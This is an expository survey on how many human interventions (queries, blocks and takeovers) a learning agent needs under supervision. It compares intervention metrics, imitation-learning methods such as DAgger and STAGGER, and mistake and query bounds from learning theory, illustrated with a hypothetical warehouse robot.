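# How many human interventions an agent needs while it learns under supervision

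## What counts as an intervention and what it costs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a car that drives itself or a robot that packs boxes. Many agents learn by acting and make errors along the way, so a person, called the overseer, often supervises them. The overseer intervenes by answering the agent's requests for help, stopping one of its actions or taking over the controls. Interventions take human time, so anyone who trains such an agent wants to know how many it will need before it can work alone. Researchers have studied this question with theorems, simulations and real robots, but they have not agreed on what to count.

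In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing table while one person supervises it through an eight-hour shift. The numbers in this example are also hypothetical.

### Learning by trial, error and imitation

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from rewards. The state is whatever bears on the next decision: where the robot stands, what it is holding, whether someone is walking down the aisle. An action is what the robot does next, here a motor command that it issues five times a second. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The reward is a number that scores an action in a state, say one point for a delivered bin and nothing otherwise. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the agent's goal as the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of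 rewards from the starting state $s_0$:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Nobody tells the robot in advance which actions earn a reward, so it has to explore by trying actions whose effects it cannot yet predict and then repeating the ones that worked.

Imitation learning uses examples instead of rewards. A person steers the robot through some deliveries, and the robot fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs. As Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) explain in *ThriftyDAgger*, the robot then ends up in states unlike those in the recordings, where it has nothing to copy. Interactive imitation learning addresses this by having the person correct the robot while it acts. The corrections become training data, whereas in reinforcement learning an intervention may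 serve mainly as protection.

Exploration does little harm as long as the robot can make up for every error. A robot that takes a slow route loses a minute and learns something, but it can't make up for running into a coworker. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call an error catastrophic if nothing can repair it. For example, a car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards. The definitions overlap, but an overseer may also refuse to tolerate a repairable error, such as a spill that can be cleaned up.

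One kind of irreparable error is entering a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost. For example, the robot rolls off the loading dock and lies there for the rest of the shift. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the underlying problem as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. No learner can guarantee that it will do this without some assumption about the environment or outside help, such as an overseer.

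### Queries, blocks and takeovers

A query is an agent's request for help. For example, a robot might stop in front of a pallet unlike any it has seen and signal its overseer. In theoretical work by Plaut and colleagues, the overseer is a mentor who responds by showing the action they would take in the current state.

A block replaces one proposed action with a safe one. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the human sees the state and the action the agent is about to take. If that action would be catastrophic in that state, the human sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty. For example, the human might stop a robot that was about to drive forward and penalize it for the attempt.

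A takeover lasts longer than a query to a mentor, which yields one labelled state (a state with the human's action attached). If an overseer picks up the joystick, backs the robot out of a cluttered aisle for six seconds and hands control back, the takeover yields thirty labelled states at five commands a second, though neighbouring ones will look nearly identical.

Who decides when the agent gets help matters at least as much. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces how this choice developed in robotics. DAgger, an early method, queries an expert about the states that the learner reaches. HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over. ThriftyDAgger gives that decision to the robot, which calls for help when a state looks unfamiliar or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. Roboticists call a method "human-gated" if the overseer imposes help and "robot-gated" if the agent requests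 it. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses these terms to classify the whole literature.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), an example of imposed help, eight people watched a simulated robot during training and stepped in whenever they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. The number of interventions therefore depends on the person's patience as well as the robot's competence. Requested help can fail because a robot that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for it. Saunders and colleagues therefore require any algorithm that decides when to call the human to catch every novel catastrophe, either by blocking the action itself or by making sure that the human is looking.

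### Acting time and monitoring time

Suppose that the warehouse overseer takes over ten times during the eight-hour shift, for six seconds each, or one minute in total. At five steps a second, the overseer controls 300 of 144,000 steps, an intervention rate of about 0.2%. The robot is almost autonomous by this measure, but an overseer who decides when to step in must also watch for all eight hours, because they don't know in advance when they will be needed.

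Hoque and colleagues criticize human-gated methods because they need continuous monitoring and so scale badly when one person supervises several robots. In their study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, but with HG-DAgger, which is human-gated, they had no game because they had to watch all three robots.

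Watching also dominates the bill when the overseer's blocks serve to train a blocker, a classifier that later does the blocking alone. Saunders and colleagues write the human time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to process one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic observations that the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is how many observations go by for each catastrophic one. For the video game Pong they put these at 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166. The product is about 4.4 hours. The 120 dangerous moments account for 96 seconds of it; the rest went on frames in which nothing needed blocking.

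A second formula counts something else. *LazyDAgger* (2021) had proposed the number of switches between robot and human control as a measure of burden, on the view that interruptions are themselves costly. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

where $C$ is now the expected number of switches to human control in an episode, $L$ the time lost in switching there and back, and $I$ the number of actions that the overseer takes per intervention. If each switch costs the warehouse overseer twenty seconds, ten takeovers come to 260 seconds instead of 60. That is a better estimate of what interruptions cost someone who has other work. It still has no term for watching, so it flatters any method in which the human must watch.

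### Why the units do not convert

The same shift looks very different from one unit to the next.

| Unit | Value for the shift | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0 | All the help that the overseer imposed |
| Takeovers | 10 | How long each one lasted |
| Labelled states | 300 | How much the labels repeat one another |
| Share of steps | 0.2% | The number of interruptions |
| Active control | 1 minute | Switching and watching |
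| Monitoring time | 8 hours | How much of the watching was of use |

Even the number in the labelled states row depends on what the labels are for. A robot that learns by imitating the takeovers gets 300 labels. A blocker also learns from safe moments, so it gets 144,000 labels if the overseer judges every step.

Published studies use all of these. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts queries and the share of a query budget the agent used. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) reports the number of steps that involved a human and the ratio of those steps to all steps. *I3L* (2026) has separate formulas for the number of takeovers, their duration and the fraction of time they fill. That fraction is taken over annotated frames in the analysis of takeovers but over all recorded steps in the study of operators,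 so two percentages from the paper may not be comparable. *FailPoint-X* (2026) reports hours of human time. One person spent 14.0 hours in active control over 2,823 attempts, about 18 seconds each, and another 5.4 hours on annotation, which a count of takeovers would leave out.

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to convert between the number of takeovers and the time a human spends in control. The study tested navigation policies for sidewalk robots on 29 scenarios, used an automatic judge to decide when a human should take over, and varied only the assumed length of a takeover. For one existing policy, takeovers of 0.2 seconds occurred at a rate of 0.757 per second and filled 15.1% of the time. With takeovers of three seconds, the rate fell to 0.164 per second, but the human's share of the time rose to 48.1%. The rate fell because a long takeover covers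 errors that would each have triggered another short one. Both measurements are correct, even though the longer takeovers cut the rate by more than three quarters and roughly tripled the time under human control.

The ranking of methods can also change with the unit. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, Hoque and colleagues recorded 3.89 interventions and 19.8 human actions per successful training episode for SafeDAgger, an older robot-gated method, and 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions for ThriftyDAgger. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work for the human only if each switch counts as more than about eight steps. Converting between units requires the length of each takeover, the number of steps per second, the burden of a switch, and some record of whether the overseer was watching between takeovers, but few studies report all four.

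Another problem with robot-gated methods is that the intervention rate may be a setting. In ThriftyDAgger, the user specifies the share of steps at which the robot should request help (1% in these experiments), and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds to match. A rate set this way reflects how much help the user was willing to give, so it doesn't show whether the robot could have learned from less.

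### Regret

A count of interventions means little without a measure of how well the agent did. An agent that never asks for help can have a count of zero and may still have done serious damage in the warehouse. Theorists measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of a reference policy. If the overseer would have delivered 400 bins by driving the robot all day, and the learning robot delivered 340, its regret is 60 bins.

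Regret is usually measured against the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues instead use the mentor's policy, which need not be optimal, and compare the expected total reward of agent and mentor when both begin in the same state. After that, each continues from the states its own actions lead to. This matters because some definitions compare the agent only with the best it could have done from whatever state it was in. Under those definitions, the actions of a robot at the bottom of the loading dock incur no regret, because they are all equally useless.

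Total regret may keep growing as the agent runs, but theorists look for sublinear growth, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The same test applies to queries. If their number grows sublinearly, the rate of asking approaches zero and the agent becomes self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues require both regret and queries to be sublinear, since either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a robot that asks at every step and obeys has no regret, but its queries grow linearly.

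### What drives the cost

How much help a learner needs depends first on how many candidate rules it has to tell apart. The set of these rules is its hypothesis class. Suppose the robot can safely lift bins up to some whole number of kilograms between 1 and 16 but doesn't know which, so the class has sixteen rules. A 9 kg bin is safe under eight of these rules and unsafe under the other eight. Either guess may be wrong, and a correction removes half the candidates. If every later bin also splits the remaining rules in half and the robot guesses wrong each time, it makes four errors before only one rule is left.

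The Littlestone dimension of this class is four, which is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed when an adversary picks the cases. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, state that a class of $c$ thresholds has dimension $\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor$, so a learner could limit itself to nine mistakes even with a thousand candidate limits. Richer rules have higher dimensions. If a gripper has sixteen force settings and the good ones form an unbroken range with both ends unknown (or no setting works at all), their formula gives six.

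Another measure of variety is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Load limits have VC dimension one, because a limit can make a single bin safe or unsafe, but no limit makes a heavy bin safe and a lighter one unsafe. Ranges have VC dimension two, because no range includes the outer two of three settings and skips the middle one.

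If the load limit can be any real number, the VC dimension stays at one but the Littlestone dimension becomes infinite, because an adversary can always choose a weight within the range where the limit could still lie. If the weights arrive at random, few of them fall within that range as it shrinks. This is why Plaut and colleagues use VC dimension when the environment's choice of states is not too concentrated, and Littlestone dimension when the environment may choose any state.

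All of this assumes that the overseer is right. One wrong answer about the 9 kg bin eliminates the half of the class that contains the true limit, and a learner that trusts every answer never recovers it. To guard against such errors, the learner has to ask again, which requires more interventions. Overseers also miss things, and they can react too late to prevent a collision.

The number of interventions also depends on how dangerous a mistake is. Four mistakes are tolerable if each means a dropped bin, but if a mistake means a broken arm, the robot cannot guess and has to query whenever the remaining rules disagree. If the bins arrive in order from heaviest to lightest, each answer may eliminate just one rule, so the robot asks fifteen times, whereas a robot that guesses makes at most four mistakes. Timing also matters. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person can avert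 at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is often not like that, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have to understand the game to prevent it. Rare dangers can take the most time to supervise, because they raise $\rho$ and the overseer watches more uneventful footage for each useful example.

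## Query bounds when mistakes can be undone

Agents are easiest to supervise when their mistakes do no lasting harm. Suppose bins of different kinds reach the warehouse robot one at a time, and it must decide whether to lift each one. A wrong decision loses one bin and has no effect on what arrives next. In this setting, theorists can derive exact limits on the number of mistakes and, from these, limits on the number of queries.

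### Halving the list of rules

The halving algorithm extends the search for a load limit to any finite list of rules. For each new bin, the agent follows the majority of the rules still on the list, and the overseer then gives the right answer. If the majority was wrong, at least half the list was wrong, and the agent deletes those rules. With 1,024 rules, one of them correct, the first mistake leaves at most 512 and the tenth leaves only the correct one, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes, however many bins arrive and in whatever order.

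An agent never has to make more than ten mistakes to learn a class of 1,024 rules, and some classes require fewer. Suppose there are 1,024 kinds of bin and each rule marks exactly one kind as unsafe. The agent can treat every bin as safe until its first mistake, which identifies the correct rule, so this class has a Littlestone dimension of one.

A refinement of halving measures the list by its Littlestone dimension instead of its length. For each of the two possible answers, the agent computes the dimension of the set of rules that would remain, and it predicts the answer that leaves the larger dimension. If the class has dimension $d$, the two remaining sets cannot both have dimension $d$, because an adversary could then force $d+1$ mistakes. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the agent makes at most $d$ mistakes. Plaut and colleagues start from this result,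 which holds for any number of steps if some rule in the class matches all of the mentor's answers, a condition known as realizability.

These limits apply only to mistakes. The overseer still answers after every bin, so a million bins take a million answers, all but ten of which confirm what the agent did.

### Random queries under a budget

The first of three reductions by Plaut and colleagues removes most of those answers. The user fixes a budget of $k$ expected queries over $T$ steps. At each step the agent chooses its action and then queries the mentor with probability $k/T$, regardless of how hard the case looks. The answers go to an algorithm designed for full feedback, such as the refined version of halving. At all other steps the agent keeps its current rule. Because the agent acts before it hears the answer, a query improves later decisions but not the current one.

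If the full-feedback algorithm has regret of at most $R(k)$ over $k$ steps, the agent's expected regret satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

When the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, the algorithm can make at most $d$ mistakes on queried steps, which are the only steps it learns from. The decision to query does not depend on whether the agent is about to err, so on average a fraction $k/T$ of its mistakes falls on queried steps. The expected total number of mistakes is therefore at most $dT/k$.

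When $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, an agent allowed 10,000 queries, or 1% of the steps, makes at most 1,000 mistakes in expectation, and one allowed 100,000 queries makes at most 100. The number of queries times the bound on mistakes is always ten million, so the right number of queries depends on how bad a mistake is relative to a query. If they are equally bad, the bound on their combined harm is lowest at about 3,160 of each. If a mistake is a hundred times as bad, the best number of queries rises to about 31,600, with at most 316 expected mistakes.

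Without realizability, typical full-feedback regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, and the bound for 10,000 queries rises from 1,000 mistakes to about 10,000, ignoring constants. For a class with infinite Littlestone dimension but VC dimension $d$, such as real-valued load limits, $R(k)$ is of order $d \log k + 1/\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ measures how evenly the environment spreads its states. No set of states may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. Both versions assume two possible actions. With more, the agent can run one copy of the algorithm per action, and the regrets and queries of the copies add up. The other two reductions extend the guarantee to mistakes that cannot be undone.

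### Errors that compound

Unlike a wrong decision about one bin, a wrong turn in an aisle changes everything the robot sees afterwards. Researchers usually study such sequential tasks in episodes of $H$ steps, after which the environment restarts, so a mistake can ruin only the rest of its episode. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare these restarts to giving a driving agent a new car every time it crashes, and they point out that all earlier formal work on imitation relied on them.

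Behaviour cloning is imitation from recorded demonstrations alone. If the clone picks a wrong action with probability $p$ in the states that the mentor visits, and its errors stay isolated, it makes about $pH$ errors in an episode of $H$ steps. But its first error may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, and it may then err at every remaining step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors lead to a regret bound of order $pH^2$. With an error rate of 0.1% and episodes of 100 steps, the clone would average 0.1 wrong steps per episode if its errors stayed isolated, and up to 10 if they compounded.

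DAgger, the early method that queries a mentor about the states the learner reaches, attacks this problem directly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out its loop:

1. The agent trains a first policy on the mentor's demonstrations.
2. It acts in the environment, with the mentor choosing most of the actions in early rounds, and records the states it reaches.
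3. The mentor labels those states with the actions they would have taken.
4. The agent adds the new labels to all the old ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

DAgger needs 20,000 labels for twenty rounds of ten 100-step episodes, and from them the agent learns what to do after its own errors. How much this helps depends on $\mu$, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the mentor's policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot can turn round after a wrong turn, $\mu$ is small and DAgger's regret grows in proportion to the episode length $H$ instead of $H^2$. If one wrong action can lose the whole episode's reward, this advantage disappears.

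According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the guarantee also depends on the agent's training procedure having sublinear regret and on some policy achieving a low error at the visited states, and it does not ensure any particular performance from a finite amount of data.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of which states are labelled from the effect of how many labels are used, in an experiment with a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. Behaviour cloning on 26,373 labels from runs that the teacher controlled scored 66.7% on 511 test scenes. The same number of labels on states that the student reached gave 87.8%. With 111,555 labels each, DAgger scored 90.7% and behaviour cloning 78.8%. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round. The second and third rounds used about 27,000 labels each and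 added 2.0 and 1.7 points, and the confidence interval for each gain includes zero.

### Asking only where the rules disagree

DAgger was not designed to save labels, since the mentor labels the visited states whether or not the answers are in doubt. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, asked how many labels an agent needs if it chooses the states itself. The agent should ask about states that the mentor would visit, but it doesn't know the mentor's policy. If it picks states at random, it wastes questions. For example, someone teaching it to balance a bicycle would have to label many states in which the bicycle is already certain to fall.

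Their algorithm, RAIL, avoids this problem by using a simulator. In each of $H$ rounds, the agent runs its latest policy in the simulator, which generates as many unlabelled states as it needs without the mentor's help. It then learns a new policy with an active learner, a method that chooses its own queries. One such method queries a state only if two rules that fit all the earlier answers disagree about it. In the first round, the agent learns to act correctly at the first step, so the second round starts from more realistic states, and the agent acts correctly for more steps after each round.

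Let $\epsilon$ be the regret per episode that the user will tolerate. In favourable cases RAIL needs a number of labels of order

$$H \log\frac{H^3}{\epsilon} \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{H^3}{\epsilon}$$

for passive imitation, the best bound that Judah and colleagues knew of for an agent that only watches. For episodes of 100 steps with at most one point of reward per step, and a tolerated regret of one point, the expressions come to about 1,400 and 1,000,000. If the user tolerates only a tenth of a point, the first rises to about 1,600 and the second to 10,000,000. These are not forecasts of actual label counts, because both expressions omit constants, including factors that depend on the hypothesis class and on how often the guarantee may fail.

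The logarithm arises as it did with the load limits, because each answer can rule out a large part of the remaining candidates. This requires a deterministic mentor whose policy belongs to the class, and a class with finite VC dimension. The region where the remaining policies disagree must also shrink quickly enough as they approach the mentor's policy, for every distribution of states the agent meets while learning. The disagreement coefficient measures this and must be finite.

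If active learning brings no savings, RAIL can need $H$ times as many labels as passive imitation, or 100 million in the example. The proof for RAIL requires each round to reach an error rate of $\epsilon/H^3$, whereas passive imitation needs only $\epsilon/H^2$. Judah and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can save exponentially on labels in good cases without doing worse than passive imitation in others.

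### How sure the mentor is

Deleting every rule that contradicts an answer works only if the answers are always right. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a mentor whose answers vary, so the agent has to estimate how likely the mentor is to recommend each action. The margin in a state is the probability of the mentor's most likely answer minus that of the second most likely. A mentor who says "lift" 80% of the time and "leave it" 20% of the time has a margin of 0.6.

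In an approach called selective sampling, the agent keeps a best estimate of these probabilities. It measures its uncertainty in the current state as the largest difference there between its estimate and any other function in the class that fits the past answers about as well. In the simplest version, it queries whenever its estimated margin is at most twice its uncertainty. With an estimated margin of 0.6, for example, it queries if its uncertainty is 0.4 but not if it is 0.1. When it doesn't query, its choice matches the mentor's preferred action with high probability, so it makes nearly all its mistakes on steps where it also queries.

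For a finite class $F$ of candidate functions, the number of queries over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$T_m + \frac{E_m \log |F|}{m^2}$$

for any margin $m$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $T_m$ is the number of steps at which the mentor's own margin is $m$ or less, so states in which the mentor hardly prefers either action may each cost a query. $E_m$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how long the class can keep surprising the agent. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, at each state, some function nearly matches the truth on all the earlier states but still differs noticeably on this one. For linear functions the eluder dimension is of the order of the number of inputs. For a finite class it can be almost as large as the class.

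If the margin always exceeds 0.2, the class has 1,024 functions and the eluder dimension is 10, the expression comes to about 1,730 queries. Halving the margin quadruples this number. It grows with $T$ only through the logarithmic factors, because the agent eventually becomes sure enough everywhere. Random querying never reaches that point, and with 1,730 random queries in a million steps and a Littlestone dimension of 10, the bound from the first reduction still allows about 5,800 mistakes.

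Sekhari and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the star number, a closely related quantity that never exceeds the eluder dimension, so the dependence on the eluder dimension is not just a weakness of the proof. They describe a class of $\sqrt{T}$ functions for which any agent with fewer than $\sqrt{T}$ queries has an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{T}$ in some case. The rules that each declare one kind of bin unsafe show how a class can require many queries even if an agent that always gets feedback would make very few mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, all equally common, and a million bins. With an answer after every bin, the agent makes a single mistake. With answers only on request and no other feedback, it learns nothing about a kind until it asks about it, and if it never asks about the unsafe kind, it will be wrong about 1,000 times.

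In sequential tasks, Sekhari and colleagues run the same test at every step of the episode, and their bound gains a factor of $H$ and a sum over the $H$ steps. $T_m$ counts only the low-margin states that the mentor's preferred actions would lead to. Without this restriction, keeping $T_m$ small would require a human driver to be confident even in emergencies that only the learner gets into.

### Cost per trajectory and cost per state

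Asking questions has a price, and researchers disagree about whether it buys anything that ordinary demonstrations do not. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measured cost in trajectories, meaning whole episodes that the mentor either demonstrates or labels from start to finish. They found that behaviour cloning is much better than its reputation, provided that the agent trains with the logarithmic loss. This loss penalizes a policy according to how little probability it gave to the mentor's action, whereas the older analysis counted wrong actions. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$ and the class has $|\Pi|$ policies, then after $n$ demonstrations the regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

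$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Compounding errors no longer add an extra factor of $H$. The proof considers the probability that the clone and the mentor disagree at least once in an episode. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same on the mentor's episodes as on the clone's. After that disagreement, the clone can lose at most $R$.

Foster and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general. They constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected regret of at least a constant times $H/n$. An error in this task loses at most one point if the mentor's policy takes over afterwards, which should favour DAgger. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) restates their lower bounds as numbers of demonstrations,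 of order $H/\epsilon$ for a deterministic mentor and $1/\epsilon^2$ for a randomized one. Cutting the regret to a tenth thus takes ten times as many demonstrations with a deterministic mentor and a hundred times as many with a randomized one.

The new analysis also weakens the case for active imitation by lowering the number of labels required for passive imitation from order $H^3/\epsilon$ to order $H^2/\epsilon$. In the example with 100 steps and a tolerated regret of one point, that number drops from 1,000,000 to 10,000, and RAIL's advantage shrinks from a factor of about 700 to about 7. These figures again omit constants.

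These results assume that the mentor's policy is in the class and that the agent uses one set of parameters for all steps of the episode, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger can still need fewer trajectories. Foster and colleagues found other exceptions, which they consider somewhat contrived. In one, the mentor's first move is very hard to imitate but easy to correct at the second step, so an interactive agent can skip learning it. In another, a state that the mentor never visits would reveal which policy the mentor follows, but this helps only an agent that deliberately goes there, which DAgger does not do. Sekhari and colleagues showed a far larger gap for a mentor with noisy answers, where learning from demonstrations alone can take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories.

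Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, accept the result of Foster and colleagues but object to the unit. An agent that has to buy labels for an entire episode pays for many states that teach it little. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy for an episode, picks one state from it at random, asks the mentor about that state alone and updates the policy before the next episode. With $N$ labelled states and a class of $B$ policies, its regret is at most

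$$\frac{\mu H\,(\log B + 2\log(1/\delta))}{N}$$

Both bounds include their constants, so they can be compared numerically. For 1,024 policies, episodes of 100 steps with at most one point per step, a tolerated regret of one point and a 5% chance of failure, behaviour cloning needs about 8,500 demonstrations, or 850,000 labelled states. If a wrong action loses at most one point once the mentor's policy takes over, STAGGER needs about 1,300 labelled states, though part of that gap comes from looser constants in the behaviour cloning bound. If a wrong action can lose all 100 points, STAGGER needs about 129,000 labelled states, and the two bounds agree apart from constants and logarithmic terms.

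A requested label may also take more effort than a label in a demonstration, because the mentor has to understand a situation they didn't create. Li and Zhang write $C$ for the ratio of the first effort to the second, and conclude that STAGGER has the better guarantee if $C$ is much smaller than $R/\mu$, which is 100 in the example. They don't consider short takeovers, in which several consecutive labels may take less effort than the same number of separate queries.

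The experiments show a more modest saving. In four simulated walking and running tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several with half as many labelled states. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks. The experiments do not test the theorem itself, because the proofs cover discrete actions and the simulated bodies have continuous ones.

STAGGER also has a cold-start problem, which Li and Zhang illustrate with an agent that drives along the edge of a cliff. An untrained agent falls off almost at once and stays at the bottom for the rest of the episode. Because STAGGER asks about a random state from each episode, most of its early queries concern the bottom, where no action helps, so it learns the path slowly. An agent trained by behaviour cloning has seen the path but never the rest area beyond the slope, because the mentor doesn't go there,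 and if it ends up there it stays until the episode ends. With $S$ states, behaviour cloning can still do badly after a number of demonstrations proportional to $S$, and STAGGER after a number of queries proportional to $HS$. An agent that starts with about $S/H$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, needs only a constant number of queries to match the mentor. On the walking and running tasks, a suitable mixture of demonstrations and queries also took the least labelling effort when a query counted as twice the effort of a demonstrated label.

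### Agents that cannot copy the mentor exactly

Both of these analyses assume that the agent can represent the mentor's policy. This may not hold when a small network learns from a larger one or a robot learns from a person. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the agent can represent the mentor's value function, which gives the total reward to expect from taking each action and then following the mentor's policy. This function can be much simpler than the policy, for example when the mentor chooses among equally good actions in a complicated way.

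Under this assumption, they proved a lower bound: an agent that learns only from recorded demonstrations needs a number of them that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the class of mentor policies, either of which can be enormous. An agent that queries the mentor along its own path avoids this bound. Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step of the episode at a time, and its number of queries depends instead on the size of the class of value functions. In simulations with ten rounds of queries, OVI beat both DAgger and the methods that use only demonstrations, and its lead was largest when the agent's network was much smaller than the mentor's.

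The guaranteed bound is still far too large to be practical. It grows with the fifth power of the episode's length, the fourth power of the largest total reward and the fourth power of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated regret. For episodes of ten steps, a total reward of at most one point and a tolerated regret of a tenth of a point, the bound is a billion queries before logarithmic factors.

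## Query bounds for finite or weighted sets of hypotheses when some mistakes are final

Suppose the warehouse robot begins its first shift in front of two unmarked doors. One leads to the packing area, where it will earn a point at every step from then on, and the other leads to a shaft that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The robot has to choose before it knows anything about either door, and it learns which is which too late to use that knowledge.

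If the robot picks the left door with probability $p$, it loses about $pT$ points over $T$ steps when the shaft is on the left and $(1-p)T$ when it is on the right. One of these is at least $T/2$, so every learner has linear regret in one of the two warehouses. Standing still also earns nothing. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of environments and adds that the usual learning algorithms do worse than a learner that gambles once, because they keep exploring at random and eventually enter every trap they come across.

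A single query solves the problem if the mentor knows the doors. More may be needed when there are many possible warehouses and each answer rules out only some of them.

### The price of never guessing

*Knows What It Knows* (KWIK; Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that is not allowed to guess. An adversary picks the true rule from a known class and then presents cases one by one. For each case, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", which amounts to a query because it is told the right answer only then. One wrong answer fails the whole run. A KWIK learner keeps the probability of a failed run below a chosen level and says "I don't know" at most a fixed number of times, however long the run lasts.

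If the class has $N$ rules and the answers contain no errors, the simplest KWIK learner queries only when the remaining rules disagree. Each query eliminates at least one rule, so the learner makes at most $N-1$ queries. With 1,024 rules, the limit is 1,023 queries, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes.

Some classes do require that many queries. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show this in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, using the class of rules that each mark one kind of bin as unsafe. Suppose there are again 1,024 kinds, and the adversary sends the robot one bin of each. Only one rule marks the first bin as unsafe, but that rule could be the true one, so the robot has to query. The answer "safe" eliminates only that rule. The same happens with each later bin, until 1,023 answers have left a single rule. The robot would make only one mistake if it guessed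 "safe" each time instead of querying, but even one is unacceptable if the unsafe bin explodes.

The bound of $N-1$ is exact whenever every group of two or more rules has a case on which one rule gives a different answer from all the others. Load limits satisfy this condition, because there is always a bin that only the highest remaining limit allows.

Other classes need far fewer queries than their size suggests. Li and colleagues describe a bar in which one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 possible groups, but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 queries are enough to predict every fight. Even an infinite class can need few queries. A robot learning the distance from any place on a floor to a hidden beacon needs at most three answers, since three circles that are not centred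 on one line meet in at most one point. But rules that require several yes-or-no features to hold at once can need a very large number of queries. With 40 features, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{20}$ queries, about a million. When they wrote the paper, Li and colleagues knew of no dimension that predicts the number of KWIK queries as the Littlestone dimension predicts the number of mistakes.

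Allowing even one mistake removes the need for most of these queries. Sayedi and colleagues proved that a learner allowed one mistake needs at most about $\sqrt{2N}$ queries, or 45 for 1,024 rules. A simpler version of their argument gives a weaker bound of 62. The robot goes with the majority if fewer than 32 rules disagree with it, and queries otherwise. Each query then removes at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 32 queries before the first mistake. The mistake leaves at most 31 rules, which the robot can tell apart with at most 30 more queries and no more guessing. Adjusting the threshold as rules are removed lowers the total to about 45. With $k$ permitted mistakes the limit is $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$, so four mistakes reduce it to 20. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm that uses the structure of the particular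 class.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up. A warehouse with a single irreplaceable robot is in the same position. With a second egg, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks.

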